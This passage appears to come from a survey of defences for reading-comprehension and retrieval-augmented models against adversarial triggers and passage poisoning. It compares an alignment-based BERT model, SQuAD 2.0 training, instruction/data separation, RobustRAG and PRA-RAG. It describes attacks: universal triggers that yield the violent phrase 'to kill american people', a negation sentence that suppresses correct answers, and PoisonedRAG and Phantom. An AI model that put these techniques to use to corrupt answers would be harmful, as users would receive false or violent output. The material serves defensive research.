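2. BERT produces an embedding for each part, and the dot product of two embeddings shows how well a question part matches a passage part.
3. A beam search looks for the set of matches with the highest total score. Parts that are next to each other in the question must match parts no more than three links apart in the passage.
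4. The match for the question word identifies the sentence that should contain the answer, and an ordinary BERT model extracts the answer from that sentence.

The question "Why did he walk?" and the passage about Tesla can serve as an example, with invented scores. In the genuine sentence, "why" matches "for exercise" with a score of 5, "he" matches "Tesla" with 7 and "walk" matches "walked" with 9, for a total of 21. In the trigger, "why" might match "to kill american people" with 8, but "he" and "walk" match poorly, with scores of 1 and 2, for a total of 11. The limit on distance keeps the model from combining the trigger's match for "why" with the genuine sentence's matches for "he" and "walk", because nothing links the trigger to the genuine sentence.

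Chen and Durrett tested this model and an ordinary BERT model on the SQuAD triggers. Both were trained only on SQuAD, without any attacked passages. The table gives F1 before and after the attack.

| Question type | Alignment model, before | BERT, before | Alignment model, after | BERT, after | Alignment model, fall | BERT, fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 75.1 | 76.5 | 71.3 | 59.7 | 3.8 | 16.8 |
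| Who | 84.7 | 87.1 | 82.7 | 78.5 | 2.0 | 8.6 |
| When | 88.4 | 90.3 | 82.8 | 80.9 | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| Where | 83.6 | 84.1 | 81.4 | 75.8 | 2.2 | 8.3 |

The alignment model lost less than BERT on every type of question and scored higher under attack. The triggers also lowered BERT's scores, most of all on "why" questions, even though BERT is a newer design than the models in the 2019 experiments.

However, F1 measures accuracy, not how often the model returned the violent phrase. BERT's 16.8-point drop on "why" questions could come from other wrong answers, such as part of the trigger or an unrelated span. The phrase could also have replaced answers that were already wrong, which would not lower F1. If the phrase always scored 0, BERT could have returned it on at most 40.3% of "why" questions and the alignment model on at most 28.7%.

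The test was also easier than a determined attack. Wallace and colleagues had built their triggers on BiDAF, and Chen and Durrett did not report searching for triggers against their own model. Such a search might work, because BERT reads the whole passage before producing the embeddings, so added words can change the scores of matches elsewhere. But the attacker would still have to write text that supports every part of an unknown question. An attacker who knows the question can do this more easily, and the alignment model did much worse on distracting sentences, although its F1 of 50.5 on passages attacked with AddSent was still higher than BERT's 39.2.

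The main drawback is lower accuracy on ordinary passages, where the alignment model's F1 was 84.5, compared with 87.8 for BERT. These figures and those in the table cover only questions that contain a question word and that the language-analysis program could parse. For other questions, Chen and Durrett used ordinary BERT, which lacks this protection.

The match scores also help determine when the model should not answer. When Chen and Durrett required any names in the question to match exactly, F1 under attack from distracting sentences rose by 8.6 points to 71.4, but the model answered only 60% of the questions. BERT's confidence was a poor guide on these passages, since its most confident answers were often wrong.

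### Training on unanswerable questions

SQuAD 2.0 gives a model practice in not answering. Its unanswerable questions resemble answerable ones and share many words with their passages, so the model has to learn that shared words are not enough. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, trained three models on either SQuAD 1.1, the original version, or SQuAD 2.0. One of the models was SpanBERT, a version of BERT that learns by filling in whole phrases. The researchers then added distracting sentences to the passages of answerable questions.

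| Model | Training data | F1 before → after attack | Right answer became wrong | Right answer became "no answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.1 | 88.4 → 63.8 | 28.7% | Not possible |
| BERT | 2.0 | 78.4 → 55.2 | 10.9% | 14.7% |
| RoBERTa | 1.1 | 91.5 → 70.5 | 24.5% | Not possible |
| RoBERTa | 2.0 | 84.8 → 58.0 | 8.0% | 20.5% |
| SpanBERT | 1.1 | 91.5 → 68.6 | 26.7% | Not possible |
| SpanBERT | 2.0 | 85.8 → 58.9 | 8.3% | 20.1% |

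Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 have lower F1 scores, both with and without an attack, but F1 counts "no answer" as a failure on these questions, just like a wrong answer. The fourth column matters more for someone worried about harmful answers, and the rate there fell by more than half for all three models. A home assistant that says it found no answer is less useful than one that answers correctly, but safer than one that reads out a threat.

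Tran and colleagues instead tried to recover the lost accuracy by making the models trained on SQuAD 2.0 give their best answer even when "no answer" had the highest score. F1 under attack then rose to between 69.6 and 75.8, 4.6 to 7.2 points higher than for the same models trained on SQuAD 1.1. The models had therefore learned something about choosing between answers as well as about declining to answer. But a system can use this method only when it knows that the passage contains an answer, and it can then no longer decline to answer.

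An attacker can also exploit a model's tendency to decline questions. Tran and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the question's words but put "not" before an adjective. F1 fell by 57 to 61 points, and 38% to 45% of questions went from a right answer to "no answer". Anyone who can edit the page could use this to suppress correct answers.

They did not test universal triggers. A trigger's target answer would have to outscore "no answer" as well as every other span, which should make the attack harder. But an attacker can include the "no answer" score in the loss and search for words that lower it.

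### Treating passages as data

To protect a generative model from hidden instructions, a developer can mark where the passage begins and ends, and train the model on passages that contain commands, paired with responses that answer the user's question as if the commands were not there. The model should learn to use the passage as a source of information without following commands in it. However, it may also ignore instructions in the passage that the user wants it to follow, such as the steps in a manual.

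Training a model to separate instructions from data is unlikely to stop a trigger that contains no instruction. Reading comprehension models already treat the whole passage as data, and the 2019 triggers still worked on them. A generative model can separate instructions from data perfectly and still give a false answer because the data is false. Preference training made some chat models resist triggers that elicit harmful replies, but it has the same weakness, since a false answer to a harmless question may contain nothing the model was trained to refuse.

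*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured how often false text fooled a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment replaced retrieved passages with fluent false ones, so it did not test whether an attacker could get the retriever to select them. The model was fooled 0.4% of the time with no corrupted passages, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. The abstract does not mention testing a model trained to ignore hidden instructions, so the results show how large the remaining problem is, not that this defence fails.

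A model can perform worse with false documents than with none. *RAGStress* (2026) reports that one model's score fell to 27% when its documents contained factual errors, well below its score without retrieval.

Separating instructions from data might still help against some optimised triggers. A model that has learned to ignore commands in documents might resist Phantom, whose optimised tokens reinforce a hidden instruction, but the attacker could search for new tokens that work against that model too.

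### Answering from each passage separately

A system can limit the influence of any one passage without deciding whether its text is an instruction, a trigger or a false claim. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage, or each small group of passages, separately. In one version, a program extracts keywords from the answers, counts each keyword at most once per answer and discards the rare ones. The model then answers the question again using only the remaining keywords. A keyword survives if its count is at least

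min(α × n, β)

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and α and β are settings the developer chooses.

Suppose the system retrieves five passages for "Why did Tesla walk?", one of them poisoned, with α = 0.5 and β = 3. The model answers "exercise" from three of the genuine passages, "I don't know" from the fourth, and "to kill american people" from the poisoned one. Excluding "I don't know" leaves four usable answers, so a keyword must appear in at least two to be kept. "Exercise" appears in three and is kept, while "kill" and "american people" appear in only one and are removed before the model writes its final answer.

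The defence is weaker when few passages contain the answer. If only one genuine passage mentions exercise and the other three lead to "I don't know", two answers are usable and the threshold falls to one. Keywords from both answers survive, and the model may choose the violent phrase. If the system reads only one web page, it has no other passages to compare it with.

Xiang and colleagues use simple voting to explain how a formal guarantee works. They count the votes from the genuine passages and check whether the leading answer is ahead by more than the number of poisoned passages. In the first example, "exercise" leads by three votes to none, so one poisoned passage can't change the result, whatever it contains. If two genuine passages supported "exercise" and one supported "health", the lead would be only one vote. A poisoned passage supporting "health" could then force a tie, so there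 would be no guarantee.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system, but only if the number of poisoned passages retrieved stays within an assumed limit and enough genuine passages support the right answer. Xiang and colleagues calculate it for test questions with known answers and known genuine passages, so someone using the system can't rely on it to check whether a particular answer is safe.

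RobustRAG was mainly tested with one poisoned passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, it answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. It could guarantee a correct answer under attack for 38% of questions. It reduced the success rate of actual attacks using false claims and hidden instructions from over 90% to about 10%. The 38% figure may understate the protection against harmful answers, since the system can block a violent phrase and still give a wrong answer.

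In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared RobustRAG with their own defence and others. They gave Mistral-7B eight passages per question and poisoned 20% of them using PoisonedRAG. TrustRAG is designed to filter out poisoned passages, partly by using information the model learned in training.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack, Natural Questions | Accuracy under attack, Natural Questions | Attack success, Natural Questions | Attack success, HotpotQA |
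|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 26% | 46% | 48% |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 66% | 9% | 24% |
| TrustRAG | 65% | 62% | 3% | 10% |
| PRA-RAG | 60% | 62% | 1% | 3% |

RobustRAG had the highest accuracy on Natural Questions but let through more attacks than the other two defences. It averaged 27 seconds per question, compared with 6 for PRA-RAG. Its effect on accuracy without an attack depended on the model. With Vicuna-7B, that accuracy fell from 67% to 48% on Natural Questions. Answering from each document separately could also fail on questions that need facts from two documents, though the results don't isolate this problem. Tan and colleagues ran the rival defences with default settings, which may have favoured their own method.

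PRA-RAG combines passages before the model answers. It forms every possible group of a chosen size, computes an embedding for each group and selects the one closest to the majority. If one of five passages is poisoned, six of the ten possible pairs are clean, which is a majority. With eight passages in groups of three, 35 of the 56 groups are clean if one passage is poisoned, but only 20 if two are. Since 20% of eight is 1.6 passages, it is unclear whether all the tests met the condition for the guarantee.

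The guarantee also covers only how far poisoning can move the combined embedding, not whether the answer is right. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the average limit was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, which leaves room for a large change in meaning. The measured success rates are therefore better evidence for PRA-RAG than its guarantee, but they cover only false claims and other poisoned texts, not hidden instructions, which Tan and colleagues set aside.

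Both defences depend on the attacker controlling only a few of the retrieved passages. A universal trigger weakens that assumption, because an attacker can paste the same text into many pages without building a new attack for each. The pages still have to rank highly for the question, but if most of the retrieved passages contain the trigger, the vote can select the violent phrase.
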